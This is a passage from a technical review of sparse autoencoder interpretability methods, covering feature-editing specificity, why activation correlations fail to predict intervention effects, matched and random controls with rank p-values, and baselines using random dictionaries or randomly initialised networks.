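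Editing a single feature doesn't guarantee specificity. Makelov and colleagues point out that an SAE could have a separate feature for every combination of two names and their order. To change "Mary" to another name, an experimenter would swap one feature for another, but the swap would replace everything the activation contained about the sentence. They therefore measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. The weight of feature i is

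wᵢ = zᵢdᵢ · (x̂ − b_dec) / ‖x̂ − b_dec‖²

and the weights of all the active features add up to 1. If a reconstruction (3, 4) consists of (3, 0) from one feature and (0, 4) from another, with b_dec at zero, the weights are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64. In the SAE with a feature for every combination, the swapped feature has a weight of 1.

Makelov and colleagues then tried to change a name or the order of the names by removing one feature and adding another. They counted an edit as accurate if the model's prediction matched the one it made when they patched in activations from a sentence with the desired change. TopK and gated SAEs trained on the task's sentences were competitive with directions computed from labelled examples, but standard ReLU SAEs did much worse.

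### Why activation patterns don't determine effects

Researchers often select a feature because its activity correlates with a behaviour, and then assume that changing the feature will change the behaviour. Guo and colleagues prove that this inference fails in general. Their result is easiest to see in a case with two numbers that are equal on every natural prompt, so that every activation vector has the form (t, t). Suppose the network's output is

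x₂ + c(x₁ − x₂)

for some constant c. On every natural prompt, the second term vanishes and the output is t, so x₁ predicts the output perfectly whatever c is. But adding 1 to x₁ alone changes the output by c, which could be 0, 100 or −100. No analysis of the natural prompts can determine which.

If an edit moves the activations, on average, in a direction in which the natural data don't vary, those data are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign. This holds whether the data are analyzed with correlations, differences between averages, statistical tests or trained classifiers. It assumes that the network's response could be any of a broad class of functions. An experimenter with access to the weights can remove this ambiguity for small edits by computing the gradient.

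The limitation was severe in Guo and colleagues' data, where steering moved activations almost entirely in directions along which the observed prompts did not vary. They compared prompts only within groups of at most eleven that shared the same answer and length. Larger samples would cover more directions.

Guo and colleagues then explain why predictions from activation data go wrong. They take a linear probe, a regression that predicts the output from a feature's activity, and use its slope to predict the effect of an edit. A second theorem divides the difference between this prediction and the true effect of a small edit into three parts:

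- The slope fitted across prompts may differ from the network's local sensitivity at each prompt.
- Other parts of the activation vary along with the feature on natural prompts, but the edit leaves them unchanged. In the example with two numbers, this part accounts for the whole discrepancy.
- With ablation, the size of the edit varies between prompts, and the feature may be strongest where the network is most or least sensitive to it.

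The tests covered eleven tasks, using SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For features selected by an association-based method, the typical effect of a small push was 3–5% of what the probe predicted. When single features were ablated, the gradient gave the correct sign in 91–97% of the cases where the ablation had an effect, compared with 17–35% for the probe.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe, which read only the last token. Many of the features were never active at that token, so the probe predicted no effect, and the researchers counted this as a wrong sign. Probes that averaged over all positions avoided most of this problem but still overstated the effects. The gradient also had an advantage because it comes from the network itself.

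The choice of method also changes which features a researcher selects. In one task, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature ranked first by the association-based method barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though the edit was only a quarter as large. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it does not show how common the problem is. On held-out prompts, sets of features chosen by gradient had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation in every model and task tested. They also had larger average effects than sets chosen by the association-based method in three of the four models.

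### Features that match a true direction but never activate

A nearly perfect match to a true feature doesn't guarantee an effect. Bal tested this on a toy network that had to store 32 known features in eight dimensions. The network stored 22 well and dropped the rest. Bal trained two TopK SAEs with 128 features each on the network's activations, one with a suitable k of 4 and the other deliberately degraded with a k of 13. A true feature counted as recovered if the closest decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it.

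| | k = 4 | k = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| True features recovered, out of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the matching SAE feature never activated | 2 | 3 |
| Median specificity of ablation | 134 | 68 |
| Median specificity of steering | 38 | 17 |

These figures come from Bal's second, more tightly controlled run. The abstract's much higher figure of 77% comes from the first run. It refers to 17 of the degraded SAE's 22 closest matches, and Bal identifies only one of these matches as passing the 0.90 threshold.

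All five inactive matches in the table have the same explanation. The toy network stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, as in the superposition example with four features in two dimensions. The comparison ignored the sign, so one SAE feature counted as the closest match for both members of a pair. That SAE feature was active for only one member, because an SAE's strengths can't be negative.

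Ablating such a feature had no effect on the member for which it was inactive, but steering the activations in the opposite direction raised that member's output with a specificity of 143 to 310. A researcher who ran only the ablation might have concluded that the direction was useless, and one who only steered might have concluded that the SAE feature tracked both members of the pair.

The matching rule partly causes this problem. If it had used signed similarities, none of the five matches would have passed the threshold, and another SAE feature might have been a better match. The audit also trained only one SAE of each kind, so the exact rates mean little. Checking whether a matched feature ever activates takes only one pass through the encoder and should come before any ablation.

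Bal also tried the method on a public SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. Only seven had a matching direction, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those matches never activated. The median specificity of ablation was 1.6 (95% interval 0.05 to 5.3), which means that removing a typical matched feature affected words for its own concept only slightly more than words for the other concepts. Seven features are too few for a firm conclusion, but the median is far below the toy network's values, which were above 100.

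### Effects that depend on the context

Removing a feature always moves the activation vector along the same line, by −zᵢdᵢ. Later layers also respond to the rest of the vector and to other tokens, so the same change can have different effects. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(r + s), where the feature contributes r = 3 and the context contributes s. Removing the feature lowers the output by 3 if s is 5, but has no effect if s is −5, because the output is already 0.

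Hoang and colleagues measured how much the effects of a feature vary in Gemma-2-2B. For each context that activated the feature, they recorded the change in the model's raw scores for all possible next tokens,

Δ = logits(x̂ − zᵢdᵢ) − logits(x̂)

and asked whether these changes pointed in similar directions. They examined up to 64 contexts per feature and excluded features with fewer than eight usable ones.

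One group of features was involved in recalling which country a city is in. Removing one of these features rarely had a consistent effect, such as always making "France" less likely. Of the 10,632 features with enough data in three SAEs, only 25 caused changes that mostly pointed in one direction. For a further 14% to 36%, depending on the SAE, the changes had some simpler structure, usually spanning several directions. The rest showed no clear pattern.

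Features active during copying, rule-following and translation were even less consistent. Hoang and colleagues examined 239 cases across four tasks and three SAEs, and found a single direction in three of the cases. They classified 74 as diffuse and couldn't assign 159 to any of their categories.

These features may still have a consistent role, because whether an effect looks consistent depends partly on how the experimenter describes it. A feature that helps copy a word should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the scores has to change direction. A better prediction is that removing the feature lowers the score of whichever word the model is supposed to copy. Similarly, a country feature may affect place names in one sentence and languages in another.

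Averaging can hide this variation. If removing a feature raises the correct answer's score by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is 0, although the feature matters on every prompt. Reporting the average size of the effects alongside their signed average would reveal the variation, as would testing separate groups of prompts. An experimenter who tests only the prompts that activate a feature most strongly may miss the variation, because those prompts often resemble each other.

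## What a random-feature control rules out

Suppose a researcher removes a feature labelled "legal text", and the model's logit for "court" drops by 0.6. The feature's role in the network could explain the drop, but so could the size of the edit or the way the researcher found the feature. As a control, the researcher can repeat the experiment with something that shares one of these two properties but lacks the supposed role. If the logit drops by the same amount, the shared property is enough to explain the result.

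### Why an effect alone proves little

Any large enough push changes a network's output. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) pushed the activations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open chat model, along random directions. Each push had length 1,000, compared with an average of 1,577 for the activation vectors themselves. The model still produced most of its tomato soup recipes, but across all the prompts the variety of words in its replies fell to 65% of normal. Someone who had tested only one of these directions, and had a label for it, could have mistaken this general effect for something specific to that direction.

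The other problem is selection. A researcher who picks the feature with the largest effect from an SAE with 16,384 features has 16,384 chances of a lucky result. Suppose none of the features has a real effect on "court", but the measured effects scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15 logits because the prompts are few and varied. The largest drop will then typically be about 0.6 logits, or four standard deviations, even though a feature chosen in advance would show a drop that large by chance only about once in 30,000 tries.

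### A control for each rival explanation

The simplest control is to push the activations by the same amount in a random direction, at the same token positions. If "court" drops just as far, the size of the push explains the result.

When an experimenter steers several features at once, the control push has to be as long as their combined push. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered three Qwen features together, each with a coefficient of −500. The three unit-length directions added up to a vector of length 1.91, so the total push had length 955, and the fair comparison was with random pushes of about 1,000. On Llama 3.1 8B, matching the length changed the conclusion. Steering three features at a coefficient of −10 ruined 5 of 24 replies to practical questions, while steering one of them at −10 ruined none of 30. But when the single push was as long as the combined one, it ruined 3 of 24, too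 close to 5 of 24 to show that the combination mattered.

A scrambled feature is a feature's decoder direction with its entries shuffled. Shuffling preserves the direction's length and the values of its entries, so this control can rule out the explanation that any direction with a few very large entries would have the same effect.

Using another feature from the same SAE as the control can rule out the explanation that ablating any learned direction would have the same effect. But most features are inactive on most tokens, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing, so almost any feature will have a larger effect than an inactive control. To avoid this, the experimenter can choose controls that are active on the same tokens, or subtract the control's direction at the tested feature's strength.

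Ablation also removes more from the network when a feature is active often or strongly. Ablating a feature that is active on 5% of tokens at a strength of 20 may do more damage than ablating one that is active on 0.1% of tokens at a strength of 2, whatever the two represent. Using control features with a similar frequency and strength rules out these differences as the explanation for a larger effect.

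A feature's direction may also lie close to the embedding of "court", the model's input vector for that token. Pushing along any direction near that vector might change the token's score. The right control is a feature whose direction is equally close to the embedding but that isn't specific to the word.

Finally, the edit may disrupt the model generally. To test this, the experimenter can ablate the legal feature and measure the score for an unrelated word, such as "banana", or ablate an unrelated feature, such as one for fruit, and measure the score for "court". If ablating the legal feature also lowers the score for "banana" by 0.6, the feature's effect has little to do with law.

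### Beating 99 controls

Suppose the experimenter ablates the legal feature and 99 matched controls, and the legal feature lowers "court" the most. If it were no different from the controls, each of the 100 features would be equally likely to come first, so the chance of this result would be 1/100. This is its rank p-value. With m controls, b of which do at least as well as the feature, the general formula is

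p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

If three of the 99 controls had matched or beaten the legal feature, p would be 4/100.

The number of random directions limits how small a rank p-value can be. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions on Qwen, so the lowest possible p-value was 1/51, or about 0.02. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama they used only five, which gives a minimum of 1/6. They generated 24 replies for each direction, and the resulting 120 replies are enough to estimate the damage rate fairly precisely for those five directions, but much less precisely for random directions in general.

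The calculation also assumes that the experimenter chose the feature without using the test prompts. Suppose they measured 1,000 features on these prompts, picked the one that lowered "court" the most, and compared it with 99 other features on the same prompts. If none of the 1,099 features has a real effect, the largest measured effect is equally likely to belong to any of them. The chosen feature therefore beats all 99 controls with probability 1,000/1,099, or 91%, even though the formula still gives p = 0.01.

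One fix is to choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another. If the feature scored well on the first set only by luck, its chance of beating all 99 random controls on the second returns to 1/100.

The new prompts have to be independent of the old ones. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the researchers divided Wikipedia text into contiguous blocks so that they chose and tested features on different articles. Of the 600 features they chose, 118 had the same label, the token "send" in the name "Townsend". The token appeared 140 times in the text used for choosing features, always in a single article, and never in the test text, so the researchers couldn't test these 118 features. If they had instead shuffled short passages from all the articles, parts of the Townsend article would probably have ended up on both sides, and the features could have seemed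 to pass an independent test.

In *When Trees Are Not Enough*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE for Gemma-2-2B that also learns which features are narrower versions of others. For each letter of the alphabet, they used probes to find the feature that best indicated words starting with that letter, then tested these 26 features on 416 other prompts. Ablating the feature changed the target score by 3.91 logits on average, and adding it changed the score by 4.79. Random directions of the same length and unrelated SAE features changed the score by at most 0.14 logits on average.

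A gap that large makes the size of the edit an unlikely explanation, but the average for the controls could understate their effects. A random direction is as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so if the 0.14 is an average of signed effects, the individual effects could be much larger and mostly cancel out. Ranking each feature against the individual controls would avoid this problem.

Testing on new prompts doesn't solve every selection problem. A search for the feature that lowers "court" the most might find one that damages all of the model's predictions, and that feature would do the same on new prompts. The other repair, choosing the controls by the same procedure as the feature, can help. The experimenter could search for the features that most lower "banana", "ladder" and 97 other words, and then measure how much each of them lowers "court".

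The same idea can correct for luck without new prompts. The experimenter shuffles the labels that say which prompts are legal, repeats the search, and records the winning feature's score. After 99 shuffles, they compare the real winner with the 99 winners from the shuffled searches instead of with 99 ordinary features. In the earlier example, where no feature had a real effect, the shuffled winners would also lower the logit for "court" by about 0.6, so the legal feature would no longer stand out.

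Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used a test of this kind when looking for features that were more active on replies about philosophical topics than on others. They randomly reassigned the replies to groups 200 times, each time recording the largest difference in average activation across all the features. They report p < 0.005, which is what the formula gives if the real maximum exceeds all 200 others (1/201). This confirms that activity differs between the groups, but it doesn't test the effect of an intervention. To test that, they would also have had to steer the top features from the shuffled data.

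### Why random directions are the weaker control

A network's activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. SAEs are trained to reconstruct real activations, so their feature directions concentrate where the activations vary, while a random direction is spread across all directions. Later layers have also learned to respond to that variation. An arbitrary SAE feature may therefore disturb the network more than a random direction does. If so, finding that a feature has a larger effect than random directions shows only that it is a learned direction.

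Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments are consistent with this. Their prompts included three practical tasks: writing a recipe for tomato soup, explaining a car engine and changing a flat tyre. The features they steered had nothing to do with these tasks. On Qwen, for example, the labels were philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder about the cosmos. They then compared the damage with that from random pushes of about the same length:

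| Model and edit | Type of damage | Features | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, three features | Placeholder codes in place of content | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Gemma, three features | Broken text | 21 of 36 (58.3%) | 2 of 120 (1.7%) |
| Llama, three features | Broken text | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 0 of 120 |
| Llama, one feature | Broken text | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 0 of 120 |

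The placeholder text on Qwen was laid out like a recipe, with codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. Four of the seven cases were soup recipes, so the result depends heavily on one prompt. But the contrast is even clearer within that prompt, at 4 of 12 replies against 2 of 400. The Qwen and Gemma results come from steering three features at once, so they provide little evidence about any single feature.

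The three Qwen features stand out when compared only with random directions. In a stricter test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared them with five other groups of three features that were active on the practical tasks but unrelated to the philosophical vocabulary. They matched these groups to the original one on total length and on the angles between the directions. None of the 360 replies contained placeholder codes, but by the usual measure of broken text, all five groups did more damage than the original one, with rates from 8.3% to 54.2% against 4.2%.

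The damage from the original group is unusual in kind but not in amount. If the researchers had measured only broken text and used only random directions for comparison, they could have credited these features with an effect that many others share. The same doubt applies to the Gemma and Llama results in the table, because they are compared with random directions.

The comparison can also depend on how the experimenter measures damage. When the researchers steered Llama in the opposite direction, their detector for broken text flagged none of the replies from feature steering and 2.5% of those from random directions, which makes the random directions look worse. But the detector checks only for very short replies and for words or characters repeated many times in a row, so it misses text that recycles whole phrases. Measured by word variety, feature steering looks worse. Variety fell to 42%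 of normal for the three features and 79% for the single feature, compared with 94% for the random directions.

The choice between random directions and other features may matter less when the measure is narrow. Shen and colleagues measured only the score for the target letter, and both kinds of control barely changed it on average. A feature for an unrelated concept can disrupt a recipe in many ways, but there is no particular reason to expect it to favour words starting with "M".

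### Controls that are equally active

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares features with others that are about equally active. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on each of two layers of Pythia-160M and two of Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most overrepresented when the feature was active. If "court" follows 0.1% of all tokens but 5% of the tokens on which a feature is active, the feature's enrichment for "court" is 50. They then selected the 150 most enriched features from each SAE.

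Next, they ablated each feature on separate text and measured how much the model's loss rose where the labelled token came next, and how much it rose everywhere else. They counted a feature as supported if ablating it raised the loss on the labelled token, and if that rise exceeded the rise elsewhere by more than 1.96 times the standard error of the difference.

Each feature had three controls from the same SAE, with similar frequency and strength but a different label. The researchers put the controls through the same test, using the original feature's token. They excluded 191 features whose token was too rare in the test text and four that had no suitable control, leaving 405 features.

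| Model and layer | Features tested | Features supported | Matched controls supported | Known directions detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 93 | 24% | 0% | 79% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 111 | 54% | 0% | 100% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 99 | 42% | 2% | 7% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 102 | 58% | 0% | 55% |
| All | 405 | 45% | 0.5% | |

The 45-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 58 points, so differences in overall activity can't explain the results. The 0.5% rate is low partly because the researchers judged each feature's three controls by majority. When they used only the first control, the rate was 2%, about what chance would produce with a cutoff of 1.96 standard errors.

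A control matched on overall frequency can still be active mostly at different positions from the original feature, because the controls were deliberately chosen to have different labels. Ablating it would then remove little where the labelled token comes next. A stricter control would remove as much as ablating the original feature does, at the same positions.

The test may have missed effects in some of the other 55% of the features. To check, the researchers used a positive control, an edit that should pass. For each token, they ablated the direction that most increases the token's score, which they found using the gradient. The last column of the table shows how often the test detected the effect. The test worked well on Pythia-160M, where 40% of the features had support, compared with none of the matched controls. On layer 8 of Pythia-410M, it detected the effect only 7% of the time,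 and in 93% of cases the ablation hurt the labelled token less than it hurt the rest of the text. The positive control therefore can't validate the test on the larger model.

In a second test, the researchers switched features on where they were normally inactive, and 65% helped to predict the labelled token. 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The second test had no matched controls, so the 65% isn't comparable with the 45%.

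The researchers also changed their procedure after seeing their first results, in which 46% of the features and 7% of the controls had support. Some of the changes were clear improvements, such as separating the text used for labelling from the text used for testing. The gap between features and controls was large both before the changes (39 points) and after (45 points). The exact rates are less certain, because support would drop from 45% to 31% if the features that were too rare to test counted as failures.

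In the same study, the researchers ran four simpler controls on each SAE, checking whether a random direction, a scrambled feature, a noisy copy of a feature and an almost dead feature could pass the enrichment test. All 16 controls failed, with an enrichment of at most 1.2 against a threshold of 4. But more than half of the real features that passed had no support from ablation. The test's ability to reject these controls is therefore weak evidence that the features it accepts have the effects their labels suggest.

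### Controls that point towards the same token

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) ablated features that respond to a single token and its variants, and measured the change in the token's score. They tested 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the layers, the score dropped significantly more than when they ablated other features of similar strength. About ten of 208 tests would pass at the 5% level by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass.

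The researchers had found these features by looking for decoder directions close to a token's embedding, so the drop could be a side effect of where the directions point. To test this, they looked for controls whose cosine similarity to the same embedding was within 0.02 of the original feature's. They found 315 such controls for 590 single-token features in five layers of Gemma-2-2B. The median change was −0.0032 logits for the single-token features and +0.00004 for the controls. The difference was highly significant overall and significant in four of the five layers. In layer 6, which had only 11 controls, the difference had the opposite sign.

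The effect is real but tiny. If the other logits stay the same, a change of −0.0032 in the token's logit lowers its odds by about 0.3%. The p-value is low because the comparison includes hundreds of features, and it doesn't mean that removing a typical feature would noticeably change the model's output.

Close matches were also rare. The typical single-token feature on Gemma had at most two, and on Llama 3.1 8B it had none, because hardly any other features pointed so directly at a token. For a second comparison, Cho and colleagues therefore used the five nearest features they could find, however far away. The single-token features had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine layers. Five of the nine show the range:

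| Model and layer | Average change, single-token features | Average change, nearest controls |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | −0.012 | +0.005 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.475 | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 1 | −1.908 | −1.318 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 24 | −0.404 | −0.217 |

In layer 1 of Llama, removing a single-token feature cuts the odds of its token by about 85%. Removing one of the feature's nearest controls cuts them by about 73%, so most of the drop isn't unique to single-token features. The controls were also poor matches, since their cosine similarity to the token's embedding was typically 0.51 lower than the feature's. Removing closer matches might have cut the odds even more, though on Gemma a control's similarity to the embedding had almost no relation to the damage from removing it.

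The Llama case shows a general limit of matching. If pointing at a token's embedding is part of what makes a feature a single-token feature, no control can share that property and still be a different kind of feature. The experiment then can't separate the two explanations, however many features the SAE has.

### What a passed control leaves open

A feature's effect can be larger than that of every control even when its label describes only part of that effect. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested a Gemma feature labelled as a disclaimer about being an AI. When they pushed the activations against its direction, the share of replies with such a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, as the label predicts. The text stayed fluent, but the share of replies written as "we" also rose from 6% to 100%, which the label does not predict.

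Pushes matched in size can also still be larger than normal. On Qwen, pushes along both the feature directions and the random ones made the activation vectors about 50% longer. The comparison shows that direction matters at that size, but it doesn't show what the feature does at its usual strength.

The larger gap is between what an edit does and what the network ordinarily computes. One example is the dormant pathway that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, from work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda. A small numerical version of it would pass most of the controls above.

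Suppose the first number in an activation vector is 1 on legal texts and −1 on all others, but no later layer uses it. The second number is 0 on every natural prompt, but increasing it would cause a later layer to raise the score for "court". A researcher finds the direction (0.71, 0.71), which tracks legal texts perfectly because of the first number. They replace a cooking text's activity along this direction with that of a legal text. This adds (1, 1) to the cooking text's vector, turning (−1, 0) into (0, 1), and the score for "court" rises.

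In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction of the same length would typically change the second number by only about 0.05, so the researcher's direction has about 20 times the effect. Unrelated features would probably have little effect too, and the result would hold on new prompts. But without editing, the second number is always 0 and the network never uses it. Comparing the edit with other edits wouldn't reveal this, but recording the second number on ordinary prompts would.

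## Trained dictionaries compared with random ones

A matched control tests one feature at a time. Researchers can also test a whole SAE by comparing its benchmark scores with those of an SAE that has random parts. If both score equally well, the scores don't show that the network itself uses the trained directions.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained three kinds of baseline SAE on the same text, in the same order and with the same settings as ordinary SAEs, but with one restriction each:

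- In a frozen-decoder SAE, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value. Training adjusts only the encoder and the biases.
- In a frozen-encoder SAE, every encoder row keeps its random starting value, so chance decides which inputs a feature responds to most. Training adjusts the thresholds and the decoder.
- In a soft-frozen SAE, both parts train, but each decoder direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. If a training step moves it further away, the algorithm pulls it back to that limit.

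The idea for the soft-frozen SAE came from watching an ordinary JumpReLU SAE train. After 5% of the training steps, its explained variance had reached 0.80, close to the final 0.86, although most decoder directions had barely moved.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features per SAE and 500 million tokens of web text. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features per token. In sparse probing, the researcher picks the feature whose average activity differs most between two kinds of text, such as French and non-French, and trains a classifier on that feature alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5. RAVEL is a benchmark for editing facts.

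| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE had the interpretability score of 0.87 mentioned earlier (the paper also gives it as 0.88), close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90. The frozen-encoder SAE did much worse, with only about 30% of its features scoring above 0.7.

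Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with the best baseline on each measure, and no single baseline comes close on all of them. The soft-frozen SAE comes closest on explained variance, interpretability and RAVEL, and the frozen decoder comes closest on probing. The frozen decoder also benefited from random directions drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, which favours directions along which the activations vary. With uniformly random directions, its explained variance was 0.43 instead of 0.57.

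The researchers repeated the comparison at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a baseline, better one-feature probing in 21, and better RAVEL scores in 20. Each SAE had only three seeds, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two SAEs perform equally well. Results vary enough between seeds that the true difference between the RAVEL scores of 0.73 and 0.72 could be about 0.1 in either direction.

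### Why a partly random dictionary can edit facts

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests whether an experimenter can change one fact about something without changing others. In the earlier example of moving Paris to Japan, the SAE encodes the activation vectors for "Paris" and "Tokyo". A mask trained on examples selects some of the features. The experimenter replaces their strengths in the Paris code with those from the Tokyo code, decodes the result and lets the model continue.

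A successful edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French. The "cause" score measures how often the targeted fact changes, and the "isolation" score how often the other facts stay the same. The RAVEL score is the average of the two.

The mask can select a group of features, so no single feature has to represent only the country. Suppose a network stores the country along the first axis and the language along the second, and an SAE has two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Raising either feature by 1 changes both facts, but raising both by 1 adds (1.6, 0), which changes only the country. An SAE with 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions has an enormous number of such groups, even if the directions are random, and its trained encoder can activate combinations that rebuild each city's vector. Korznikov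 and colleagues suggest that the frozen-decoder SAE works this way, though they haven't confirmed it.

However, the frozen decoder's RAVEL score in the table is 0.55, only slightly above what an edit that does nothing would get. Such an edit would score 0 on cause and 1 on isolation, for an average of 0.5. Results from the other two layers are hard to use because they are also close to 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, and the baselines 0.48 to 0.52. One frozen-decoder SAE for Llama had an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy at chance, and still scored 0.485. The similar scores mainly show that none of the SAEs could edit the facts well at those layers.

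The soft-frozen SAE's score of 0.73 at layer 12 needs a different explanation, because training can make its directions less random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can be 0.8 times that starting direction plus 0.6 times any unit vector at a right angle to it. Training can therefore give each feature a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any useful direction, while a random direction in 2,304 dimensions typically has a similarity of only 0.02.

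Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has practically no chance of having a similarity of 0.8 or more with any of the random starts. That rules out an exact match between a soft-frozen direction and a typical true feature, but not a substantial overlap. When they raised the required similarity between each direction and its start to 0.95, which limits the learned part to about 0.31, the RAVEL score fell only to 0.68. With fixed, uniformly random directions, the score was 0.56. A small learned part therefore seems enough for most of the editing performance. The soft-frozen result is good evidence that RAVEL doesn't require accurate directions, but it doesn't show that random directions edit as well as learned ones.

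### SAEs trained on random networks

Researchers can also randomise the network instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained network with three random versions. One had the model's weights from before training. The other two had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings.

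They also included a noise control, which gave the trained network a new random vector each time a token appeared, so "cat" had a different vector at every occurrence. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 features and scored the labels with the fuzzing test described earlier.

The labels for the random networks scored about as well as those for the trained network in many settings, while the noise control scored near chance. The gap was larger in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that label scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

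A random network can produce features with accurate labels because it still receives real text. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, where z lists a few active properties, such as which token is present. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The properties and their strengths stay the same, and only the directions change. An SAE that finds a feature for the token "lock" in a random network has therefore found a real property, but the network didn't learn it. Heap and colleagues also found that random MLPs can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

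Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones, the entropy of each feature's activity over tokens. This entropy is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it stayed low, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The noise control also had high entropy, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of abstraction.

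Recurrence across seeds also distinguishes trained networks from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a random GPT-2 and found that the share of stable features fell sharply, although feature labels could still score well. They call this test a "dead-salmon" baseline, after a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead fish.

A feature can be easy to label and still not recur across training runs. Its label scores well if someone can describe when the feature is active, and "the token 'lock'" is an easy description in any network. But independent runs will find the same feature only if the activations favour its direction strongly enough. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these SAEs had 16,384 features, so an SAE can't give each token its own feature. In a random network, little determines which tokens should share a feature, so each run may group them differently.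 This is a guess, but it would explain why easily described features don't recur there.

Checking whether features recur across runs should also identify soft-frozen SAEs, if each run has its own random start. Two features from different runs that had learned exactly the same thing would still have a similarity of only about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual threshold of 0.7.

### Whether the benchmarks are too blunt

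A near-tie between trained and random SAEs could also mean that the benchmark doesn't distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. For one part of the audit, Chanin made two damaged versions of a Gemma Scope SAE. One had its decoder shuffled so that features received each other's directions. The other had all its weights replaced with random ones but kept about the same number of active features.

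| Measure | Original | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Label score | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins an SAE's reconstructions, but it doesn't affect probing or label scores, because these depend only on when features are active. The near-ties on these two measures are therefore weak evidence about whether the trained decoder directions are right. The frozen-decoder SAE had a trained encoder, so it could respond to real properties of the text even though its decoder directions were random.

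The fully random SAE scored lower on all six measures, so the benchmarks can detect an SAE that has learned nothing. But its scores of 0.74 and 0.69 could easily be mistaken for those of a mediocre SAE. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines are harder to beat because each had at least one trained part.

To measure noise, Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different evaluation seeds. For probing with one feature, a difference between two single-run scores is reliable only if it is at least 0.035. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder was 0.03, below that threshold. For label scores, the threshold is 0.016 with 1,000 sampled features. Korznikov and colleagues sampled only 200, which would raise the threshold to roughly 0.04, and their gap was 0.02 or 0.03.

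Chanin recommends abandoning two of the six measures:

- Spurious Correlation Removal trains a classifier on biased data, for example biographies in which profession and gender always go together. It then removes the SAE features most associated with gender and measures how much of the classifier's bias disappears.
- Targeted Probe Perturbation trains a separate classifier for each of several professions. It removes the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than the others.

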